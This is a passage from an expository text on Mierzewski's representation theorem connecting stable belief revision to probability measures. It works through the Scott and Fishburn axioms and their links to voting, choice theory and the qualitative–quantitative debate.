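Mierzewski mentions a simple axiom that would exclude the clash. If the lists X₁, …, Xₘ and Y₁, …, Yₘ are balanced, and worlds ω₁, …, ωₘ are such that each ωᵢ dominates Xᵢ, then at least one ωᵢ dominates Yᵢ. Every measure satisfies the axiom, but it is too weak to guarantee that a measure exists.

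A bettor is considering three horses. She would be undecided between horses 1 and 2 if only those two could have won, and likewise between horses 2 and 3, but she would pick horse 1 over horse 3. At a threshold of one half, she can be undecided between two horses only if they are equally probable. Horses 1 and 3 must therefore both be as probable as horse 2, yet horse 1 must be more probable than horse 3, so no probability fits her choices.

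She still satisfies the simple axiom, because ω₁ ≻ {ω₃} is her only dominance over a non-empty set. If rearranging the dominated sets leaves some Yᵢ empty, its partner dominates it. Otherwise every Yᵢ is {ω₃} and every partner is ω₁, so the axiom holds in both cases. To exclude such a bettor, we need an axiom that also combines the comparisons where dominance fails.

### The theorem

X ⪰ Y means that either X is a single world that dominates Y, or Y is a single world that does not dominate X. A world never dominates a set that contains it, so X ⪰ Y whenever Y is a single world in X. If X ⪰ Y, any probability measure behind the selection function must make X at least as probable as Y.

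Mierzewski applies Scott's axiom to this relation. If X₁, …, Xₘ and Y₁, …, Yₘ are balanced and Xᵢ ⪰ Yᵢ for every i, then Yᵢ ⪰ Xᵢ for every i. In the example with x and y, the axiom fails for these lists:

| Xᵢ | Yᵢ | Why Xᵢ ⪰ Yᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| {x} | {a, b} | x dominates {a, b} |
| {y} | {c, d} | y dominates {c, d} |
| {a, c} | {x} | x does not dominate {a, c} |
| {b, d} | {y} | y does not dominate {b, d} |

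Every world occurs once in each of the first two columns, but {a, b} ⪰ {x} is false.

The theorem is that, at a threshold of one half, a selection function satisfies S1 to S4 and the Scott axiom if and only if the stability rule generates it from some measure that gives every world positive probability. We require positive probabilities only for convenience, since we can leave out any worlds that the agent treats as negligible.

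Of the 189 possible selection functions on three worlds, 36 satisfy S1 to S4. The Scott axiom excludes 14 of these, all because the comparisons between single worlds are not transitive, as with the bettor who is undecided about horse 2. The other 22 come from measures, and they include all 13 that come from a plausibility ranking. In the remaining nine, one world is more probable than each of the others but has a probability of at most one half, as in the race with chances of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and in the urn with four red, three green and three blue balls.

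### Why the axioms are enough

Every measure obeys the Scott axiom. If Xᵢ ⪰ Yᵢ for every i, then each Xᵢ is at least as probable as Yᵢ. Because the lists are balanced, the probabilities of the Xᵢ and the probabilities of the Yᵢ have the same sum. So no Xᵢ can be more probable than Yᵢ, and therefore no Xᵢ dominates Yᵢ.

We still have to show that Yᵢ ⪰ Xᵢ, because the relation applies only when one side is a single world. Mierzewski proves this by counting worlds. Since no Xᵢ dominates Yᵢ, every Yᵢ must be a single world that does not dominate Xᵢ. No Xᵢ is empty, because every world dominates the empty set. The Xs must contain as many worlds in total as the Ys, which is one per entry, so each Xᵢ is also a single world. Two equally probable single worlds do not dominate each other, so the relation holds in both directions.

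To prove the other half of the theorem, we must find a measure given only that the axioms hold. The proof turns the selection function into inequalities and shows that if they had no solution, the agent would violate the Scott axiom.

1. For every world ω and every set X that does not contain it, write P(ω) − P(X) > 0 if ω dominates X, and P(X) − P(ω) ≥ 0 if it does not. When X is empty, this gives P(ω) > 0.
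2. Suppose no numbers satisfy all these inequalities. According to the transposition theorem, a classic result by the mathematician Theodore Motzkin, we can then multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers, at least one of them positive for a strict inequality, so that the left-hand sides add up to zero. The sum says that 0 > 0.
3. The inequalities contain only whole-number coefficients, so we can choose fractions as multipliers. Multiplying by a common denominator turns these into whole numbers.
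4. Copy each inequality as many times as its multiplier says. For every copy, put the side that should be larger on one list and the side that should be smaller on another. Since everything cancels, each world occurs equally often on both lists.
5. These are balanced lists with Xᵢ ⪰ Yᵢ throughout, and in at least one pair Xᵢ dominates Yᵢ. The Scott axiom forbids this.

So if the axiom holds, the inequalities have a solution, and dividing the numbers in that solution by their sum gives a probability measure. S1 to S4 ensure that σ(A) is always the smallest set whose members dominate the rest of A. The stability rule selects the smallest set whose members each outweigh the rest of A, so the measure produces exactly the selections we started with.

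In the clash between x and y, every multiplier is 1. An example with eight worlds shows why we may need others. Suppose x does not dominate any two of a, b and c, but dominates any two of d, e and f. Adding up these six comparisons gives

2[P(a) + P(b) + P(c)] ≥ 3P(x) > 2[P(d) + P(e) + P(f)].

So a, b and c must together be more probable than d, e and f. But suppose another world z dominates {a, b, c} and does not dominate {d, e, f}. Then the reverse must also hold. To make everything cancel, we enter each of the six inequalities about x once and each of the two about z twice, so the lists have ten entries each.

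Motzkin's theorem also gives a practical test. A computer can search for a measure by linear programming, the standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. For ten worlds, there are 5,110 comparisons with non-empty sets. If no measure exists, the multipliers identify a group of selections that no measure can satisfy together.

### Beliefs fix a region of measures

The theorem guarantees that a measure exists, but the measure is usually not unique. Suppose we know only the selection function of the agent who gave three horses chances of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. When only two horses can still win, she picks the lower-numbered one, so μ₁ > μ₂ > μ₃, where μᵢ is the probability that horse i wins. When all three can still win, she does not pick horse 1, so μ₁ ≤ μ₂ + μ₃, and hence μ₁ ≤ ½. Every measure that meets these conditions and gives each horse a positive probability produces her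 whole selection function.

She could, for instance, have started with 0.49, 0.48 and 0.03, or with 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. Either way, she believes that horse 3 will lose, but this belief has a probability of 0.97 in the first case and 0.68 in the second. The measures on three worlds form a triangle, and those that fit her selections fill a smaller triangle with one twenty-fourth of the area. Mierzewski shows that, in general, the inequalities divide the space of measures into regions, and that two measures that give every world positive probability produce the same selection function exactly when they lie in the same region.

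Two people can even share every belief and every plan for revising it while disagreeing about which of two propositions is more likely. Suppose one gives four horses chances of 0.38, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.14, and the other gives them 0.36, 0.31, 0.21 and 0.12. In both cases, each horse is more probable than the next, horse 1 is more probable than horses 3 and 4 together but less probable than horses 2 and 4 together, and horse 2 is less probable than horses 3 and 4 together. These comparisons determine every selection at a threshold of one half, so the two people have the same selection function. But the first thinks that horse 1 or 4 is more likely to win than not (0.52), and the second thinks the opposite (0.48), so they would take different sides of an even bet.

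A selection function at this threshold determines a unique probability measure only if that measure is uniform, making all worlds equally probable. If any other measure fits, mixing in a small enough amount of the uniform measure changes the probabilities but not the selections. Ties between single worlds remain ties, and strict inequalities still hold. A world that was exactly as probable as a set of two or more worlds becomes slightly less probable than that set, so it still does not dominate it. An agent's beliefs and plans therefore determine her exact probabilities only if she considers all worlds equally probable, in which case she believes nothing about which world is actual beyond her evidence.

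A complete ordering of propositions can contain more information than a selection function, because it also includes ties between a world and a set of worlds. Regoli reports Peter Fishburn's test for whether an ordering fits only one positive measure. With n worlds, there must be n − 1 ties between mutually exclusive propositions, and the equations for these ties must be independent. If three horses have chances of ½, ¼ and ¼, the ordering has two such ties, one between horse 1 and the other two together, and one between horse 2 and horse 3. These ties determine all three chances. The selection function includes only the tie between horses 2 and 3, so horse 1's chance could be anywhere above ⅓ and up to ½.

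### Representing a strict and a weak ordering together

The argument from Motzkin's theorem works for any two lists of judgements about finitely many worlds, one with judgements of the form "A is more likely than B" and the other with judgements of the form "A is at least as likely as B". The judgements need not compare single worlds with sets, so Mierzewski first proves a more general theorem and then derives the result on selection functions from it.

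The general theorem concerns an agent who may have no opinion about many comparisons but has made at least one strict judgement. For any choice of her judgements, with repetitions allowed, we put the propositions she considers more likely, or at least as likely, on one list and the propositions she compares them with on a second. Some measure respects all her judgements exactly when, for every choice that includes a strict judgement, some world occurs more often on the first list than on the second.

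This answers a question that Konek raised in 2019. A measure strongly represents an agent's "at least as likely" judgements if it respects all of them and gives X a higher probability than Y whenever she judges X at least as likely as Y but not the reverse. Earlier work had given exact conditions for respecting the weak judgements and for respecting the strict ones, but meeting both conditions is not enough, because each may need a different measure. Suppose someone considers horses a and b equally likely to win but thinks "a or c" more likely than "b or c". A measure with P(a) = P(b) respects her weak judgements, and one with P(a) > P(b) respects her strict one, but no measure does both.

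Konek showed that Scott's axiom is the exact condition for strong representation if the agent judges Ω more likely than the contradiction and every proposition at least as likely as the contradiction. A measure can exist even if she has never made those judgements, so an exact condition cannot require them. But without them, Scott's axiom is too weak. If her only judgement is that horse a is more likely to win than "a or b", the axiom never applies, because b occurs on only one side however often we repeat the judgement. Mierzewski's condition rules out this judgement, since each horse occurs at most as often in {a} as in {a, b}. If she has made no strict judgements at all, a weaker condition from the 1959 paper applies instead.

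Konek also gives a reason for treating strict and weak judgements separately. Suppose you learn that Y entails X. You now think X is at least as likely as Y, but you don't know whether X also entails Y, so you have no opinion on whether Y is at least as likely as X. The usual definition of "more likely" then wrongly implies that you think X is more likely than Y. Mierzewski's theorem applies to someone in this position without requiring that judgement.

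Mierzewski remarks in a footnote that it may be a little generous to call Konek's problem open. After finishing the work, Mierzewski realised that a similar condition follows with a little effort from the 1959 paper by Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, though they neither stated it explicitly nor proved the general theorem. Regoli published an equivalent test in 1998 and linked it to their paper. To apply this test, we add up positive multiples of the agent's judgements, including at least one strict one, and check that in some world the more likely side has the greater weighted number of truths. The mathematical answer to Konek's question was therefore available two decades before Konek asked it, and Mierzewski's main contribution is the step from that answer to selection functions.

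### When only the strict comparisons fit

The bettor who is undecided about horse 2 violates the Scott axiom only because of her indecision. If we don't take that indecision to mean that two horses are exactly equally probable, many probability measures fit her beliefs, so they are less unreasonable than the violation may suggest.

Mierzewski defines a class of selection functions for agents like her. They satisfy S1 to S4 and a condition that Fishburn introduced in 1969 for strict comparisons alone. Here the condition applies to the comparisons that would have to hold if the selections came from the stability rule. A must be more probable than B if the agent would rule out all of B on learning "A or B". A must also be more probable than B if, for some third proposition D that shares no world with either, she would rule out all of B on learning "D or B" but not all of A on learning "D or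 A". Fishburn's condition says that in any list of such comparisons, at least one world must occur more often on the more probable side than on the less probable side.

For every selection function in this class, some measure respects all the strict comparisons. Under any such measure, each proposition the agent selects is stable at a threshold of one half, though it may not be the smallest stable proposition. She therefore satisfies Leitgeb's Humean thesis whatever she learns.

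For this bettor, horse 1 must be more probable than horse 3, because she would pick it over horse 3. Horse 2 must also be more probable than horse 3, because she would rule out horse 3 in favor of horse 1 but would not rule out horse 2 in favor of horse 1. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for horses 1, 2 and 3 satisfy both requirements. With these probabilities, she would pick horse 1 under the stability rule once horse 3 had lost. She stays undecided instead, so she is more cautious than the rule.

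## Links to voting and choice, and whether the axioms are free of numbers

The representation theorem does not depend on what the numbers measure. Its axioms hold whenever a function picks, from every set, the smallest group whose members each outweigh everything left over combined, and the weights can be votes, prices or kilograms. Mierzewski uses this to link the theorem to voting and economic choice. It also bears on whether the axioms describe belief in its own terms or restate probability theory.

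### One set of weights for many votes

In a voting game, some coalitions of voters win and the others lose. We can turn a selection function into one such game for each world ω by treating the worlds as voters and letting a coalition win whenever ω does not dominate it. Adding members never makes a winning coalition lose, because a world that does not dominate a set does not dominate any set containing it.

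If the threshold is one half and a measure P produces the selection function σ, then X wins in ω's game exactly when P(X) ≥ P(ω). The probabilities are the voting weights in every game, and the quota in ω's game is P(ω). Conversely, if σ obeys S1 to S4 and a single set of positive weights works in this way for all the games, dividing the weights by their total gives a measure that produces σ. At a higher threshold, the quota falls to P(ω)/k.

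Mierzewski imagines a historian studying an ancient council. The surviving records show only which groups of delegates could block which delegate. The historian suspects that each vote had a fixed weight, such as the population of the delegate's province. To test this against the records, the historian has to find one set of weights that fits all the voting games in them.

Finding weights for each game separately is not enough. The bettor who would pick horse 1 over horse 3 but is undecided between horse 2 and either of the others is a counterexample. In horse 1's game, horse 3 loses on its own and every other non-empty coalition wins, so weights of 2, 2 and 1 with a quota of 2 work. In the other two games every non-empty coalition wins, so equal weights work. But no single set of weights works for all three games, since no measure fits her choices at this threshold.

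The winning coalitions in ω's game are also the propositions whose probability is at least P(ω), so they form a Lockean set with threshold P(ω). If the horses' chances are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, there are three such sets, and the theorem gives the conditions under which one measure can produce all three. They are not belief sets in the ordinary sense, because their thresholds are below one half. The set with threshold 0.40, for example, contains both "horse 1 wins" and its negation.

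Mierzewski's main voting example is a College Council whose members each have as many votes as their department has staff: 30 for Computer Science, 25 for Mathematics, 10 for English, 4 for History, 3 for Anthropology, and 2 each for Drama and Fine Arts. Any group of members may meet as a committee, and committees decide by simple majority. A group within a larger body is stably decisive if it holds a majority in every committee that includes at least one of its members. This is stability at one half with votes in place of probabilities, so σ picks the smallest stably decisive group.

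| Body | Smallest stably decisive group |
|---|---|
| Whole council | Computer Science and Mathematics |
| Computer Science and Mathematics | Computer Science |
| English, History and Anthropology | English |
| Drama and Fine Arts | Both |
| The five arts and humanities departments | All five |

The last three rows violate the Or rule because History is in the decisive group of the five departments but not in the decisive group of the humanities alone.

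No weights could produce the same selections if every vote needed a two-thirds majority. History dominates Anthropology, so it would need more than twice Anthropology's votes. Anthropology dominates Drama and Fine Arts separately, so it would need more than twice the votes of each, and hence more than the two combined. History would then have more than twice the combined votes of Drama and Fine Arts. But History does not dominate those two together, so it could have at most twice their combined votes, which is a contradiction.

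This argument is a special case of a theorem that Mierzewski proves for every threshold of the form p/(p + q). S1 to S4 stay the same, and the Scott axiom changes only in how we count occurrences. Whenever we compare a world with a set, each occurrence on the world's side counts q times and each one on the set's side counts p times. At a threshold of two thirds, occurrences on the set's side count double.

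### A cautious chooser

If we treat worlds as options and evidence as a menu, σ describes a cautious chooser. Each option she accepts must be worth more to her than all the rejected options together, and she accepts as few as this rule allows. Suppose a dealer offers a collector three paintings that she values at £40,000, £35,000 and £25,000. She accepts the first two, since each is worth more than the third. If the dealer then withdraws the third, she accepts only the first.

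Economists have several standard conditions for consistent choice, and most of them match rules for belief.

| Condition | In words | Stability rule | Matching rule for belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | An acceptable option stays acceptable when the menu shrinks around it. | No | Or |
| Beta | If two options are acceptable on a small menu, a larger menu keeps both or neither. | Yes | None of the six rules |
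| Gamma | An option acceptable on each of two menus is acceptable on the combined menu. | Yes | Van Benthem's third condition |
| Aizerman | Withdrawing rejected options never makes another rejected option acceptable. | Yes | Cautious Monotonicity |

Mierzewski reports that gamma fails, but tests a different condition from the one the economist Amartya Sen used. Sen's gamma follows from Rational Monotonicity. The selection from the combined menu includes something from one of the two smaller menus, so by that axiom everything selected from that smaller menu is also selected from the combined one.

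Because alpha fails, none of the usual explanations of choice fits the collector. Alpha and beta characterise people who choose the best options in a ranking, which is why AGM revision satisfies both. Alpha and gamma characterise people who choose the best options under some complete comparison that need not be transitive. Alpha and the Aizerman condition describe a panel whose members each have a strict ranking and which accepts an option if some member puts it first.

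Preferences between sets of paintings don't explain the collector's choices either. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) calls choices set-rationalisable if there is a relation between sets under which no set available on the menu beats the chosen one. It shows that a single condition characterises such choices. In the form Mierzewski uses, the condition is that withdrawing rejected options changes nothing. The collector violates it. She takes the first two paintings from the full menu, when she could have taken the first alone, and takes the first alone from the smaller menu, when she could have taken both, so no fixed preference between the pair and the single painting explains both choices.

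Her behaviour is easier to understand as a way of stacking boxes, another of Mierzewski's readings. A box is safe only if it is heavier than everything above it combined, and the aim is to use as little floor space as possible. With boxes of 40, 35 and 25 kilograms, the heaviest cannot go under both of the others, so the two heaviest stand on the floor with the lightest on top. Once the lightest is gone, the 35-kilogram box can go on top of the 40-kilogram one.

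We can also apply σ repeatedly and count the steps until it rules nothing more out. With four horses whose chances are in the ratio 5:4:3:2, σ rules out horse 4, then horse 3, then horse 2. Mierzewski suggests that, very roughly, more steps indicate bigger gaps between the worlds' probabilities. This is not reliable, since at 8:4:2:1 the gaps are bigger but σ picks horse 1 in a single step.

Mierzewski finds a kind of preference behind the choices. The chooser strongly prefers A to B if, when offered all the options in A and B together, she accepts only options from A that are not in B. She always picks the smallest set such that she strongly prefers every non-empty part of it to any collection of rejected options. In particular, she strongly prefers any single accepted option to all the rejected ones together.

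Numbers enter only with the second requirement, that strong preference reflect total value. Mierzewski states that at threshold one half, the agent strongly prefers A to B exactly when A is worth more in total, but this is true only when A is a single option. For example, two options worth 3 each are together worth more than one worth 4, but an agent offered all three accepts all three, so she does not strongly prefer the pair. Mierzewski leaves open how often such choices arise in economic life.

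### Fishburn structures

Mierzewski calls a selection function a Fishburn structure if it obeys S1 to S4 and Fishburn's condition. The sets it selects may be much larger than the smallest stable one, as in the example of the bettor who is undecided about horse 2. Her strict comparisons are consistent with chances of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. With these chances, she would believe from the start that horse 1 will win if she followed the stability rule, but she actually leaves all three horses open.

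These weaker axioms have the advantage that they do not depend on the threshold. If the stability rule produces an agent's selections at some threshold of one half or more, her probabilities respect every comparison that Fishburn's condition uses, so her selection function is a Fishburn structure. The undecided bettor is one such agent, because the stability rule produces exactly her selections at a threshold of 0.6 with chances in the ratio 9:6:4. Her indecision may therefore come from a higher standard for belief rather than from caution beyond what the rule requires. The axioms are also simpler, because Fishburn's condition compares propositions of any size and does not treat single worlds specially.

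The drawback is that probabilities no longer determine beliefs. Someone who never believes anything beyond her evidence, so that σ(E) = E for every E, satisfies all the axioms. Every measure that gives each world positive probability fits her, because she never judges one possible proposition more probable than another. The axioms therefore allow her to be 99.9% sure that the shop is open without believing it. They also allow some agents whom no single threshold fits, such as certain people who apply one standard to the likely worlds and a stricter one to a group of worlds that are together less probable than any single likely world.

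### The demand not to peek

The stability rule's selection functions track conditioning only because we define them by conditioning first. Lin and Kelly regard such tracking as trivial because any acceptance rule can achieve it. They want a method of revising beliefs that does not "essentially peek at probabilities". Whether the representation theorem overcomes this objection depends on whether its axioms count as a description free of probabilities.

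There is a good case that the axioms are free of numbers, since they mention only worlds, sets and selections. Mierzewski shows that we can replace S4 with a restricted Or rule, which permits reasoning by cases from A and B if every world the agent rules out given A lies in B, and every world she rules out given B lies in A. Suppose an animal is a sparrow (40%), a turtle (20%), a pit viper (20%), a king cobra (16%) or a platypus (4%), and the threshold is one half. Given that the animal lays eggs, the agent rules out only the platypus, and she does the same given that it is venomous. The platypus lays eggs and is venomous, so the rule applies, and given "it lays eggs or is venomous" she still believes that the animal is not a platypus. With this change, the axioms are S1, S2, Rational Monotonicity, a weak form of Or, and the Scott axiom, and only the Scott axiom looks probabilistic.

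Even the counting in the Scott axiom can be stated without arithmetic for lists of a given length. Two pairs of propositions X₁, X₂ and Y₁, Y₂ are balanced exactly when X₁ ∪ X₂ = Y₁ ∪ Y₂ and X₁ ∩ X₂ = Y₁ ∩ Y₂. Longer lists are balanced when, for each j, "at least j of the Xs are true" is the same proposition as "at least j of the Ys are true". We can write these propositions with "and" and "or", as Zoltan Domotor and Krister Segerberg noticed independently. At other thresholds, we can repeat an entry p or q times instead of multiplying.

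On the other hand, no order on the worlds produces these selections, whereas AGM revision and the odds rule each need only such an order. The Scott axiom is also an infinite list of axioms, and it rules out patterns that seem objectionable only because probabilities are additive. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* includes a proof that no finite set of axioms captures the logic of comparative probability. That proof concerns comparisons between any two propositions, so it does not settle whether a finite set would suffice for selection functions.

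In that logic, a single rule can replace the infinite list. It lets a reasoner temporarily suppose that a new proposition divides a given one into two equally likely halves, much as de Finetti measured chances with imaginary coins. The rule does not carry over directly to selection functions, because splitting a world in half leaves two worlds, each with half the probability, and neither necessarily dominates what the original did. The stability rule can lose beliefs when a world is split this way.

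Mierzewski calls stable revision a halfway station between qualitative revision and comparative probability, and does not choose a side. Standards for what counts as qualitative can be very lax, which is one reason for caution. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide* points out that even a language with explicit addition has a reading without numbers, in which probabilities are strings of symbols and adding them means joining the strings end to end.

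The theorem answers the charge of triviality, because we can test a person's plans against the axioms without knowing her probabilities, and many plans fail. It is much less useful to someone who wants to reason without probabilities. With ten worlds, she could apply the odds rule if she remembered how the 45 pairs of worlds compare. To apply the stability rule, she would have to remember either 5,110 comparisons between worlds and sets or ten weights. The weights are much easier to remember, so she would have good reason to keep them.

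Mierzewski also gives a reason to treat the whole selection function, rather than present beliefs alone, as the qualitative counterpart of a probability measure. If two measures produce the same selection function, so does any mixture of them, because the inequalities that define it still hold after averaging. Present beliefs lack this property. Suppose one expert gives three horses chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 of winning, and another gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. At threshold one half, neither expert rules out any horse, but someone who holds the average of their opinions, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, believes that horse 3 will lose. Philosophers such as Levi, who represent an uncertain state of mind by a set of measures, often require the set to contain all mixtures of its members.

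### Measuring how much probability a rule needs

Mierzewski proposes asking how much probabilistic language a rule's definition needs, instead of whether the rule is qualitative. The language has a symbol P for probability, basic arithmetic, and quantifiers ("for every proposition" and "for some proposition"). We write the condition for believing A in this language and look at the pattern of quantifiers and the kind of arithmetic it uses.

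| Rule | When the agent believes A | Quantifiers | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockean thesis | P(A) ≥ t | None | Comparison with a constant |
| Stability rule | Some non-empty S entails A, and every non-empty part of S is more than k times as probable as everything outside S. | "Some", then "every" | Sums and fixed multiples |
| Keith Lehrer's rule (1974) | P(A) ≥ t, and no proposition at least as probable as A would lower A's probability. | "Every" | Products of probabilities |
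| Douven's rule (2002) | A's probability is above t, and A belongs to no self-undermining set. | Over sets of propositions | Conditional probabilities |

The quantifiers show how many propositions an agent has to check to apply a rule. A Lockean agent needs only the probability of A, while an agent who follows the stability rule has to search all the propositions for a suitable S. Some rules need more than polynomials. One of Mierzewski's examples assigns to each proposition X the most even measure that gives X at least probability t. The agent finds which of these measures is closest to her own, and the corresponding proposition is her strongest belief. Standard ways of measuring this closeness use logarithms.

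The difference between sums and products matters most for computation. In *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide*, Ibeling, Icard, Mierzewski and Mossé show that deciding whether a set of purely additive statements about probability can all be true is no harder than the same problem for ordinary propositional logic. Once the statements involve products, even just through claims about independence, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution in the real numbers, which computer scientists believe to be harder. Products can also force irrational probabilities. If "A and B" is exactly as likely as not, and A given B is exactly as likely as B, then B has probability 1/√2. By contrast, any selection function that the stability rule produces on finitely many worlds also comes from rational probabilities and a rational threshold.

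By this measure, the stability rule has less demanding arithmetic than Lehrer's rule but more demanding quantifiers, so the proposal does not rank all rules in a single order. It also does not capture the distinction that Lin and Kelly care about. Under their odds rule, an agent believes A when, for every world outside A, some world is more than q times as probable. That definition also alternates "every" and "some" and uses fixed multiples of probabilities. The odds rule seems more qualitative because it compares worlds only in pairs, and that difference does not show up in either the quantifiers or the arithmetic.
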